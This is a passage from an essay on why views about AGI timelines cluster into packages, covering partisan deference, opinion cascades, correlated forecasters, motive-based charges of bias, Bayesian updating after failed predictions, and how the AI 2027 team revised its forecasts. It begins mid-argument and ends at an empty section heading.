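The paper cites several experiments in support. In one, Trump and Biden voters read a persuasive message about a policy and moved towards its position by about the same amount whether or not they learned that their own leader opposed it. In another, partisans moved towards positions taken by the other party's leader. These results are hard to reconcile with blind loyalty, and they contrast with Cohen's experiments on party cues. They don't establish that people were aiming at the truth, because people could listen to an argument for other reasons.

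A third result complicates the study of belief packages. Small payments for correct answers narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by at least 60%, so some of the apparent disagreement must have come from people who gave answers they didn't believe to support their side.

The philosopher Elise Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, accepts that people may defer to others who independently share their values. She doubts that most partisans do this, because their values often come from their party. In one study she cites, 53% of people whose party and opinion on an issue no longer matched changed their opinion, and only 28% changed their party.

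Woodard adds that deferring out of loyalty isn't rational, so Ben's beliefs would be badly founded even if his friends were right about everything.

Partisan trust may not be very reliable either. Woodard cites research in which less sophisticated voters were worse at choosing the candidate who suited them when they relied heavily on shortcuts such as party. More sophisticated voters, who need the help least, usually benefited. She also describes an experiment in which people sorting unfamiliar shapes preferred to take advice from someone who shared their politics over someone who was better at the task, even though they could see both track records.

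The 2024 paper replies that participants may have expected someone with different politics to take a silly task less seriously, or even to mislead them. This seems strained, because participants could see who had been more accurate. The paper's reply about values is better. Parties are closely tied to class, race and region, so someone who follows her party on a new policy may be relying on others who know how it would affect people like her.

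For AGI, shared values can justify deferring to someone on much less than a whole package of beliefs. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's values has a reason to listen to him about whether governments should slow AI development, which is partly a question of values, but has no similar reason to accept his date for an automated coder. Woodard recommends holding fewer opinions and researching them better, and suspending judgement or taking a more moderate view on the rest. When people do defer, she recommends considering more than party in choosing whom to trust. Dora could follow this advice by asking who has worked on controlling AI systems.

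### Drifting apart by looking at the evidence

People's beliefs can also diverge even if they trust no one. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that this happens when evidence is ambiguous, meaning it is reasonable to be unsure how to respond to it. In the word puzzle P?A?ET, for example, each question mark stands for a missing letter. Someone who finds "planet" knows the puzzle has a solution, but someone who finds no word can't tell whether there is no solution or she has missed it.

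Dorst used such puzzles in an experiment. A coin toss decided whether each puzzle had a solution. For one group, heads meant the puzzle had a solution and tails meant it didn't. For the other group, the rule was reversed. Participants knew their rule and had a few seconds to look at each puzzle before saying how likely heads was. Confidence in heads averaged 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. In a comparison condition, participants saw marbles drawn from urns, which is much easier evidence to interpret, and the two groups' estimates diverged significantly less.

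On the usual theory of rational belief, nobody should be able to predict which way her own opinion will move. Suppose half the puzzles have solutions and a person finds half of those. If she finds a word, she becomes certain that there is one. If she doesn't, her confidence should fall from 1/2 to 1/3. On average it stays where it was:

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

Dorst thinks she may also pick up subtle hints that a string looks like a word, without being sure that she has. Suppose these raise her confidence to 2/3 when she has missed a real solution. Her average is then

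1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.58.

She is never further from the truth than the first reasoner and sometimes closer to it, yet across many puzzles she leans towards heads. Dorst compares this to looking for flaws in an argument. People are better at finding flaws in arguments against their own side, and finding a flaw is easier to interpret than failing to find one. Two people who examine the same studies about guns can therefore move in opposite directions, even though each thinks reasonably at every step.

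Dorst's theory deals with one claim at a time, so it doesn't explain packages by itself. It could contribute to them if a camp teaches its members to find flaws in the other side's arguments on several subjects at once. In the same month, a new employee at an organisation that expects AGI soon might learn rebuttals to the arguments that AGI is far off and that it will be easy to control. The employee's opinions on both subjects would then drift toward the camp's.

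Dorst doesn't think people who have drifted in this way need to lower their confidence, which is hard to accept when the drift is large. In his main example, a person starts with even odds on whether most of a long series of coins landed heads, and can predict that she will end up very confident that they did. At the start, she must also expect that confidence to be misplaced almost half the time. Dorst replies that she later forgets the details of each puzzle, and that at each step she expects the change to make her more accurate. But an onlooker who knew which kind of puzzle she had been given would discount her confidence, and she seems to have the same reason to discount it herself.

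### Scenes and early movers

O'Gara, who found views on AGI suspiciously correlated, suggests they spread through what he calls intellectual scenes. He thinks most people can't develop a useful worldview alone, and that interesting new ones often grow out of these scenes. A few thinkers supply many of the ideas, each of which makes more sense alongside the others. A larger group accepts, develops and acts on them. Members share offices or online forums, and feel less pressure to defer to outsiders who don't accept their assumptions.

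O'Gara meant this mostly as praise. He admired Epoch for creating its own scene, although he disagreed with its ideas, and he wanted more groups to do the same. His theory resembles Hedden's model of opinion leaders and followers, except that followers in a scene help improve the ideas they adopt. A package can spread this way without anyone being disloyal or dishonest. Someone who joins a group to study trends in computing power may hear its views on China over lunch, find them sensible and never look into the alternatives.

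One reader replied to O'Gara that people could easily disprove his suspicion by successfully defending their views under scrutiny. A good defence would show that the views have support, which matters more than where they came from. But it wouldn't show that anyone reached those views independently, because people in a scene learn its arguments along with its conclusions.

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested how arbitrary the resulting package can be. They ran two online experiments with 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans, using 20 statements on which people had few settled opinions, about subjects such as robot lawyers, cryptocurrencies and great books. They randomly divided participants into ten separate "worlds". Participants in eight worlds could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree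 with each statement, while those in the other two couldn't.

In the first experiment, which the researchers presented as a survey, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement in the two worlds without this information. In the other eight worlds, the average gap between the parties was more than twice as large, and which party took which side was close to random. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Between any two of the eight worlds, the parties swapped sides on an average of 49% of the statements.

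The first ten people to answer had a lot of influence. The difference between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the difference among everyone who answered later in the same world. Results from the worlds without influence predicted this later difference less well. Macy and colleagues give that correlation as 0.18 in one part of the paper and 0.43 in another.

Whole packages of beliefs also formed, and they differed from world to world. Of the 190 pairs of statements, 129 were significantly correlated in at least one of the eight worlds, but the correlations in one world explained only about 3% of the variation in those of another. For example, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think that life would be better in 100 years in one of the worlds, but more likely to think so in another. Members of any of these worlds could no doubt have invented a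 principle that united their party's positions.

Macy and colleagues found weaker effects in their second experiment, a game with a $100 prize for predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. Participants first had to choose an explanation for their party's position, which probably made them think about what the statement meant. The correlation between early movers' answers and later answers fell to 0.42, and answers from the worlds without influence became the better predictor, at 0.69. Early movers therefore matter most when people have little reason of their own to prefer one answer.

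The experiments don't rule out loyalty. Every question began by reminding participants of their party, so some may have followed it because they wanted to belong. Participants also saw only which party was ahead, not by how much, which made an early lead hard to reverse. But the experiments give a real example of a package with no shared principle behind it, whereas Ben's case was hypothetical.

In AI, this matters most for questions that were new when a camp first took a position and that direct evidence doesn't settle. Epoch's views on China may be an example. A member of a camp can ask whether she would now believe the opposite if the first influential essay had argued for it. If so, she should lower her confidence to what the arguments alone support. This test gives her little reason to doubt that AI has become much better at programming, because anyone in any camp can check that.

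### Counting the witnesses

A member might answer that hundreds of intelligent people agree with her, and that this must count for something. How much it counts depends on how they came to agree. Start with even odds on a claim and suppose that each person has a 60% chance of being right. If ten people independently endorse the claim, the odds in its favour become

(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1,

or about 98%. If nine of them simply copied the tenth, the odds are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The nine followers have added nothing, because they would have said the same whether or not the claim was true.

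Followers who check what they repeat are worth more. Suppose ten people hear a claim from one leader and always repeat it if it is true, but each has an independent 10% chance of noticing if it is false. If all ten repeat it, the odds rise to

1.5 × (1 / 0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 4.3 to 1,

or 81%. This is why the accuracy defence of partisan trust has some force. A trusted network can add evidence if experts within it would speak up when something was wrong. It is also the best case for O'Gara's scenes, provided that their members feel as free to contradict the leading thinkers as to ignore outsiders.

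Numerical forecasts such as AGI dates need a different calculation. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to about 4.8. Adding thousands more would never bring it above five. The errors needn't come from deference, since forecasters also rely on the same few benchmarks. A member who has counted each colleague as a separate witness should therefore lower her confidence, even if every one of them is honest and well informed.

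### Who speaks in public

In the cases so far, people's beliefs really were correlated. But beliefs can also seem correlated because of who we hear from. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, half the people hold belief A, half hold an unrelated belief B, and those who hold both or neither are four times as likely to speak in public as those who hold just one.

| Beliefs | People | Share who speak | Speakers |
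|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 2,500 | 4% | 100 |
| Only A | 2,500 | 1% | 25 |
| Only B | 2,500 | 1% | 25 |
| Neither | 2,500 | 4% | 100 |

In the whole population, the correlation between A and B is zero. Among the 250 speakers, 125 hold each belief, and the correlation is

(100 × 100 − 25 × 25) / (125 × 125) = 0.6.

This correlation appears even though nobody has changed her mind, copied anyone or reasoned from a shared premise. If people with a matching pair of beliefs are k times as likely to speak as people with a mismatched pair, the correlation among speakers is (k − 1) / (k + 1). When k = 2.2, the correlation is 0.375, as strong as the one between two beliefs that depended on one root in the earlier example.

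The factor of four is invented, but something similar might happen with AGI. Debate organisers want a typical member of each camp. A writer who expects AGI soon but thinks it will be easy to control has to explain herself to both audiences and may please neither. Some writers with mixed views, such as Scott Alexander, still have a large readership.

Selection of this kind gives speakers no reason to doubt their beliefs, because it affects only who speaks, not how anyone formed an opinion. But it can mislead listeners. Dora may notice that most speakers who share her view of AI research also think control is hard, and take this as confirmation that the two views go together. In the example, 80% of the speakers who hold A also hold B, but only 50% of all people who hold A do.

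If Dora and other listeners then adopt both beliefs from the speakers they trust, the correlation will spread to people who never speak in public. A survey of the whole population would then find a real correlation.

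## Are AGI forecasts shaped by what forecasters want to be true?

People who expect AGI soon and people who expect it later often accuse each other of wishful thinking. Predicting an early date can bring money, attention and a sense of importance, while predicting a late one protects a reputation and is easier to live with. Critics usually have decent evidence that a forecaster would gain from predicting a particular date, but very little evidence that the prospect of gaining influenced her forecast.

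### Money and attention

In July 2019, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published "The AI Timelines Scam" on LessWrong, a forum where many people with short timelines debate. She argued that people who say AGI is near find it easier to get money and attention, whether they want to build it or to make it safe. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected something like AGI within ten years. She also examined hostile Twitter replies to Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, and took them as a sign that the field discouraged public doubt.

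Taylor's evidence from Twitter was weak. One of the researchers she quoted said Taylor had left out some context, and Taylor apologised and added a note. Another reader thought people were annoyed with Marcus because he seemed to claim credit for ideas that others had too.

Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected to the whole approach. He disliked the word "scam" for what might be honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. Most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked for nonprofits, so business incentives didn't explain their views. He also thought Taylor could have argued just as persuasively that people were biased towards long timelines, or towards either American political party.

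Taylor replied that a scheme can work without anyone in it knowing they are deceiving people. She agreed that some pressures favour conventional dates, and said an analysis could include those too. Another reader pointed out that nonprofits and universities sell advice, which becomes more valuable if a new technology is both very promising and very dangerous.

There is a little evidence that funders reward forecasts that AGI will come soon. One writer discussed research on enhancing human intelligence with more than five funders of work on catastrophic risks, and reported that all of them dismissed it because timelines were short. The funders may have believed this honestly, and even correctly, but a researcher who expects AGI in 2060 will still notice which projects get money. Funding could also affect public debate without changing anyone's mind, if it pays people who already expect AGI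 soon to write about it full-time.

### Fear and mutual reinforcement

Yarrow Bouchard, in *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025), gave fourteen reasons to doubt that AGI was near. Most were technical or economic, such as AI's poor scores on puzzles that people find easy. But Bouchard also described the people who predict AGI will arrive soon as an insular subculture, intolerant of even gentle criticism. Bouchard wrote that its members were "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other" and exciting or frightening one another.

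Bouchard offered this as a personal impression, without measurements. It doesn't fit later events very well, because within months Kokotajlo delayed his median forecast for strong AGI by two years. When Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in 2026, they could cite new evidence. Some of Bouchard's technical reasons have also held up poorly. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation has since verified scores of about 98% on the first version of its puzzle benchmark.

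Bouchard has become more critical since. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, from October 2025, claims there is essentially no chance of AGI within seven years. A month later, in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard wrote that people confident that AGI is very near often don't know that most experts disagree. That may be true of many followers, but not of the *AI 2027* team, which had spent two days with its main opponents that July.

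The most psychological of the charges came in June 2025 from Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he grants that AI is a real danger but suspects that some of the alarm has another source. He suggests that many of the people involved may carry pain from infancy, too early to remember in words, which makes the world look terrifying. When they describe their fears to one another, they feel heard but not comforted, so the fears grow. Valentine compares the result to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever.

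His evidence is anecdotal. At parties in the 2010s, he heard conversations keep drifting to horrors such as infinite torture, and his parents remembered earlier predictions of doom about overpopulation and unbreathable air. He isn't sure his theory is right and admits it would be hard to disprove, so he proposes checking it in January 2028. If the situation then feels much as it did in 2025, with AGI still just around the corner, he says the community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom.

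Several people replied to *Consider chilling out in 2028* that 2028 was a poor choice of date. One said that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive in 2032–2037, so a quiet 2028 would count against few of their forecasts. Another saw no reason to single out trauma from everything that could distort a prediction. A third thought AGI before 2030 was quite plausible but felt no dread and mostly wanted to relax.

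Valentine also wondered whether *AI 2027* gave a sincere forecast or a date chosen to be early enough to frighten people. Kokotajlo answered that he had believed the timeline was that short. Over the previous year, his median had moved about a year later, to the end of 2028, and he found the change "really nice, psychologically". If he had wanted to frighten people, he would have had little reason to announce a later date.

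Checking in January 2028 is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's group now than when Valentine proposed it, because the group has since forecast automated researchers for 2027. But if 2027 passes without them, that will show only that the forecast was wrong, not whether the error came from overestimating AI's research taste or from a frightened childhood.

Some of what looks like bias toward short timelines may be a choice about what to work on. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to prepare, so each person's work may matter more. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance can sensibly spend most of her time on that scenario. People who hear her talk only about that scenario will probably think she is sure it will happen.

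One respondent accepted this reasoning but doubted that it explained why early forecasts spread so well. *AI 2027* had an animated website and a video, and few people would make either for a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050. Early dates therefore make up a larger share of the forecasts the public hears than of the forecasts people make, even if every forecaster is honest.

### Reasons to prefer a late date

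Researchers can also have a professional interest in predicting late dates. AI has been through several "winters", when funding collapsed after promised results didn't arrive, and people who lived through one may fear another. In the discussion of Taylor's post, one reader said that many AI researchers associated short timelines with hype and saw long ones as more scientifically respectable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's most famous researchers, were among those then saying that AGI was far away. Outside the field, someone who predicts the end of ordinary work within five years risks sounding like a crank.

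Comfort is another possible motive, since people who expect AGI to arrive late can save for retirement and plan for their children without much worry. Kokotajlo was relieved when his own forecast moved later, which suggests that this motive exists. It evidently didn't decide his forecast, because he moved it earlier again the next year. Fear and comfort could both affect the same person, and nobody has measured which is usually stronger.

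A more specific charge concerns Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who left Epoch in April 2025 to build automation at Mechanize. After listening to a three-hour interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, one reader of O'Gara's post about Epoch thought they made excellent points about bottlenecks but said nothing that justified a timeline of 25 years or more. He concluded that they had convinced themselves of late dates so that they could do the exciting work of building AI systems. In his view, believing in slow adoption also spared them from worrying that their work would cause an economic collapse.

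Another reader accused Epoch of reacting to early AGI dates with disgust instead of curiosity. Barnett replied that he had moved towards shorter timelines a few years before, and asked for examples. The critic could offer only one conversation, with a different member of Epoch, and agreed that the team seemed competent and honest enough to get a lot right.

Barnett's claim to have changed his mind is easy to confirm. In 2022 he offered to bet against people with short timelines, and later that year he wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that he had modified his views substantially. He had staked money and some reputation on late dates, so his change is good evidence that he wasn't simply protecting a position. It is weaker evidence on the other charge, because he changed his mind years before Mechanize existed and his two co-founders' dates were later than his.

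The motive doesn't explain the dates very well, though. Founders who need investors have more reason to say that AI will automate work in five years than in thirty. To feel comfortable about the project, they mainly need to believe that alignment is manageable and that change will be gradual. They seem to have doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time before they started the company. Erdil's and Besiroglu's dates also moved in opposite directions between 2023 and 2025, which is odd if the same wish shaped both.

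### Do forecasters place AGI within their own lifetimes?

Most of these charges rest on guesses about someone's private thoughts, but one older charge makes a prediction that researchers could test with numbers. Some people hope AGI will cure ageing, so they would like it to arrive before they die. The technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed that people predict a technology they long for will arrive just in time to save them, and he called this the "Maes-Garreau law".

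Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They collected 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level, some of them from the early decades of the field, and compared each date with the predictor's life expectancy. If Kelly was right, many of the dates should have fallen shortly before the predictor's expected death, but Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern.

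They did find that more than a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead. That range would suit forecasters with a different motive, since 20 years is soon enough to interest a funder and far enough away that hardly anyone will check the prediction. But 20 years is also a round guess that an honest person with little evidence might make.

A 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues provides an indirect test. In it, 352 machine learning researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If researchers wanted this to happen in their lifetimes, the more senior ones, who are generally older, should have given earlier dates. Seniority didn't predict their answers, but where they had studied as undergraduates did. Those from Asian universities expected such machines in about 30 years, and those from North American universities in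 about 74. Differences in local opinion seem more likely to explain that gap than fear of death.

Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither covers the people who dominate the present debate. Armstrong and Sotala's test also ruled out only one wish. A forecaster who wants her career to matter would be satisfied with any date before she retires, and one who wants a grant would focus on the next few years.

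### When companies ask for slower progress

Commercial interest is the simplest motive people attribute to AI companies. A company that says AGI is near can attract investors, customers and talented staff. If this motive explains their forecasts, we would expect company leaders to want to build faster and to resist anything that delays their products.

In 2026, some of the people with the most to gain from rapid AI development called for restraint. In July, laboratory staff called for slower development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he agreed.

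This counts against a simple sales motive because people who cared only about sales would be unlikely to do it. Suppose we start with equal confidence in three explanations of a company's warnings: its leaders want sales, they are sincerely worried, or they want to preserve a lead over their rivals. Suppose also that leaders who want sales would ask for slower progress 5% of the time, and leaders with either of the other motives 25% of the time. After such a request, the probability that they only want sales falls from 33% to

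0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 9%.

The request makes sincere worry and the wish to keep a lead both more likely, at about 45% each, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

These numbers are invented, but wanting to keep a lead is a realistic alternative. A company near the front loses less from a slowdown that applies to everyone than from one it undertakes alone, and new rules may burden smaller rivals more. Using outside evaluators is the first of Amodei's three steps and the only one Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. OpenAI promised to match it. That step requires some sacrifice, but less than a pause would, and the other two depend on competitors and governments.

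Some warnings may also work as advertisements, because a product that frightens its makers seems powerful. But someone who thinks that both "buy our product" and "slow us down" show a sales motive should say what a company could do that would count against it. A long pause that let competitors catch up would be a good answer.

The letter from staff asking for restraint is harder to explain by profit, because many employees at AI companies own shares in them. But someone who has spent years on AI may want to believe that she works on the most important technology in history, and asking for restraint fits that belief. People who expected AGI soon were also more likely to join these companies. The 2026 statements are therefore fairly good evidence that the people who made them believe what they say, but they don't show how those people came to believe it.

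### What a motive does to a forecast

If an umbrella seller predicts rain, her interest in selling umbrellas does not make rain less likely. Similarly, even if Taylor had proved that every early forecast in 2019 came from a desire for funding, AGI might still have been coming. To conclude that it wasn't, she would have had to assume that people's interests lead them away from the truth, and there is no general reason why they should.

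Events since 2019 illustrate this. Six years after Taylor's post, someone who had criticized AI hype in the original discussion wrote that AI's boosters had been right about the general direction, whatever their incentives, and that AI had been drastically underrated. The executives' ten-year forecast runs until 2029, so their date may still be wrong.

Taylor seems to have seen that alleging a motive wasn't enough. She wrote that she would have published a very different post, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for early AGI had merit. It is right to judge the arguments first, because a motive can help explain why people accept bad arguments, but there is much less to explain if the arguments are good.

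But most people can't check all the arguments, so they rely partly on what forecasters tell them, and here a motive does matter. Suppose a forecaster is right 80% of the time about whether AGI will arrive by a certain year. You start with even odds, and she says it will. If she has no relevant motive, you should now be 80% confident. If there is a probability m that she would say "yes" whatever the evidence, your confidence should be

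(m + 0.8 × (1 − m)) / (1 + m).

| Chance that her motive decides the answer | Your confidence after she says "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 54% |
| 100% | 50% |

The motive can make her testimony worthless, but it can't make it evidence for the opposite answer. In the last row, her "yes" leaves your estimate unchanged. If she says "no", you should be 80% confident that she is right in every row but the last, because only an honest judgement could have produced that answer. This is why it is worth noticing when Kokotajlo moves his date later or Barnett moves his earlier.

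Bouchard proposes giving no weight to the predictions of anyone who is confident in short timelines. That may be reasonable for someone who only repeats a date from a podcast, but it seems much too harsh for forecasters who publish their models and revise them in public.

A motive makes forecasts weaker evidence when a whole group shares it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared motive makes all ten members of a group say "yes", and that otherwise they judge independently, each with 80% accuracy. If all ten say "yes", your confidence that they are right should rise from 50% to only about 53%, compared with 60% after hearing from just one of them. Ten independent judges would all be right only about 11% of the time, so unanimity is mostly a sign that the motive decided their answers. The effect would be weaker if honest members also shared a model, since they would then agree more often.

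A person's motive for making an argument hardly matters if anyone can check the argument. But someone with a motive can still leave out opposing arguments, so a reader who knows of the motive should look for what is missing. Some forecasters keep part of their reasoning private because they fear it would help others build AGI, so listeners can't check that part and have to trust them. In the 2019 discussion, one reader suggested that such forecasters could at least publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their confidence comes from reasons they won't share. Listeners could then limit their doubts about motive to that share of the confidence.

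## Should one failed prediction bring down the rest of the package?

Suppose it is clear by 2029 that Anna was wrong to believe a shortage of real-world data wouldn't delay AGI. She could drop that belief and keep the other five. Whether this is reasonable depends on why she held them. If she derived all six from her premise that AI will soon do the work of AI researchers, the failure is evidence against that premise and therefore against the other five.

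We can use the earlier example of six beliefs with one root to see how bad the news is. The root had a 50% chance of being right, and each belief was right with probability 0.9 if the root was right and 0.3 if it was wrong. After one belief fails, the probability that the root is right is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125.

Each of the other five beliefs is then right with probability

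0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.375,

down from 0.6. A single mistake has made all five more likely to be false than true. A second failure would reduce the root to 2% and each remaining belief to 31%. Successes work the other way, since one confirmed belief would raise the root and each of the other beliefs to 75%.

Someone who drops the failed belief and keeps the other five unchanged is not reasoning from a shared model. He may have separate evidence for each belief, in which case he is right not to change the others, but then a shared model doesn't explain why he agrees with his camp. Or, like Ben, he may have friends who dropped one belief and kept the rest.

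A failed belief lowers the others much less if it was only weakly linked to the root. If its probability was 65% with the root true and 55% with the root false, its failure would lower the root from 50% to 44% and the other beliefs from 60% to 56%. But the forecaster has to decide how strong the link is before she knows the result. Otherwise she could count a belief as strong support for her model while it looks true, then dismiss it as a side issue when it turns out false.

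A failure can also damage some parts of a package and spare others. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted AGI by 2027. The scorecard lists three major predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one as clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. This error matters most for the essay's claims about geopolitics, presumably because a country can't stay ahead for long with methods that its rivals can download. It matters much less for the AGI timeline.

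### What else could have been wrong?

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction from it, they also need auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they know that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this idea to all our beliefs, and added that we can keep any belief if we change enough of the others.

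Anna's prediction about data also needed an auxiliary assumption, that automated researchers could make up for missing data, perhaps by building realistic simulations. Suppose she thought this was 70% likely, whether or not her premise was true. If it is false, her premise makes no difference to the prediction, which is then a coin toss. The prediction would fail with probability

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22

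if her premise is true, and

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64

if it is false. After the failure, her confidence in the premise should fall from 50% to

0.22 / (0.22 + 0.64) ≈ 26%,

and not all the way to 12.5%. Her confidence in the auxiliary assumption should fall from 70% to about 65%. So the auxiliary assumption gives her a real defence, but she still has to give up about half her confidence in the premise.

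The right division of blame depends on how confident she was at the start:

| Confidence in the premise before | Premise after the failure | Auxiliary assumption after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 75% |
| 50% | 26% | 65% |
| 90% | 76% | 43% |

Someone who was nearly sure of the premise will mostly blame the auxiliary assumption, while a sceptic will become more confident that the auxiliary assumption was true. Both are reasoning correctly from the same failure. They can settle the matter by testing the auxiliary assumption separately. If the simulations worked well, someone who initially gave the premise a 50% chance should lower that to 12.5%. If the simulations didn't work well, she can return to 50%.

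### Good and bad repairs

In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such defences. Scientists protect the central claims of a theory, which he called its hard core, by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it. He thought this was fine if the adjustments led to new predictions, some of which came true. If the adjustments only explain away one failure after another, the theory is degenerating.

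Astronomers twice tried to reconcile Newton's theory with a failed prediction by proposing an unknown planet, and it worked only once. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't moving as the theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where he had told them to look. Mercury's orbit didn't fit the theory either, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without it.

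Nobody could have known which planet was real from the repair alone. Similarly, an AI forecaster who revises an assumption should be able to say what would now surprise her, ideally before the evidence comes in.

### How much of *AI 2027* has failed?

Forgetting how uncertain a forecast was makes it easy to exaggerate its failure. The year in the title *AI 2027* was roughly its authors' most likely year, not their median. In January 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects to this comparison and gives the team's medians for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table also includes the April 2026 revision, which moved both men's dates about a year and a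 half earlier.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The medians moved much more than the most likely year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview that predates the April revision, Lifland put Kokotajlo's most likely year at around 2028 or 2029. He thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose a rival view gives it 2%. If 2027 passes without AGI, someone who began with even odds on the two views should lower Kokotajlo's to

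0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98) ≈ 45%.

A bolder forecast would lose more credibility if it failed. If AGI has a 70% chance under one view and a 10% chance under its rival, the same year without AGI lowers the probability of the first view from 50% to 25%. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* raises this problem for Anthropic, whose wording sometimes suggests a probability above 50%. Redwood expects that prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027.

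The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the team's scenario. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the takeoff it describes for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and staff slows as the team expects.

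### Did anything besides the date move?

The most informative revision came in December 2025, when the team rebuilt its forecasting model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder, using Lifland's median inputs. The old model had given January 2027. The team attributes the five years to four changes:

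| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mainly about the length of task that AI can complete | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI with research before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as an input to research | About 1 year |

Only about seven months of the delay came from AI doing worse than expected on METR's measure of task length. Much more came from correcting the earlier model, which contained a bug and assumed that discoveries don't get harder to make. Lifland credits outside critics with finding some of its faults. The team also accepted part of Erdil's main objection, that research needs more than researchers, by adding experiments to the model.

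These corrections affect the camp's root belief because they concern how much AI can speed up AI research. If the rest of the package depends on that belief, the expected speed of takeoff should have changed too, and it did. In the old model, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% more time than the one before if AI improved only at choosing experiments. The new model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median, so the team became less confident in a fast takeoff but didn't abandon the idea.

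Kokotajlo also questioned whether a later date should mean a slower takeoff, though he said he wanted to think about it more. If AGI takes longer, companies will have far more computing power when it arrives, which could make takeoff extremely fast. This is a legitimate reason to separate the two beliefs, but it would also let someone keep predicting a fast takeoff however late AGI arrives. Kokotajlo still expected basically the same sequence of events as in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later.

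Beliefs about danger seem to have changed less. When a reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* asked about the probability of catastrophe, a respondent, apparently one of the team, answered that bad news about governance and good news about technical work had roughly cancelled out over the past few years. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a 2026 article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports an interview in which Kokotajlo put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 70%. Without his estimates from each time he changed his forecast date, we can't tell whether he revised that figure by a few points or left it alone. Even a stable estimate wouldn't show that he was protecting it, because the package's root belief has only a weak link to how hard alignment is.

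In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people who work on AI and AI safety were biased towards them. By mid-2024 his median had moved from 2060 to 2035, and he attributes the last three years of that change at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. He may have learned good arguments from them, but we would also expect a package to spread through a group of friends this way. His date has since stayed several years later than Kokotajlo's, so the group's influence on him evidently has limits.

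### Moving back towards 2027

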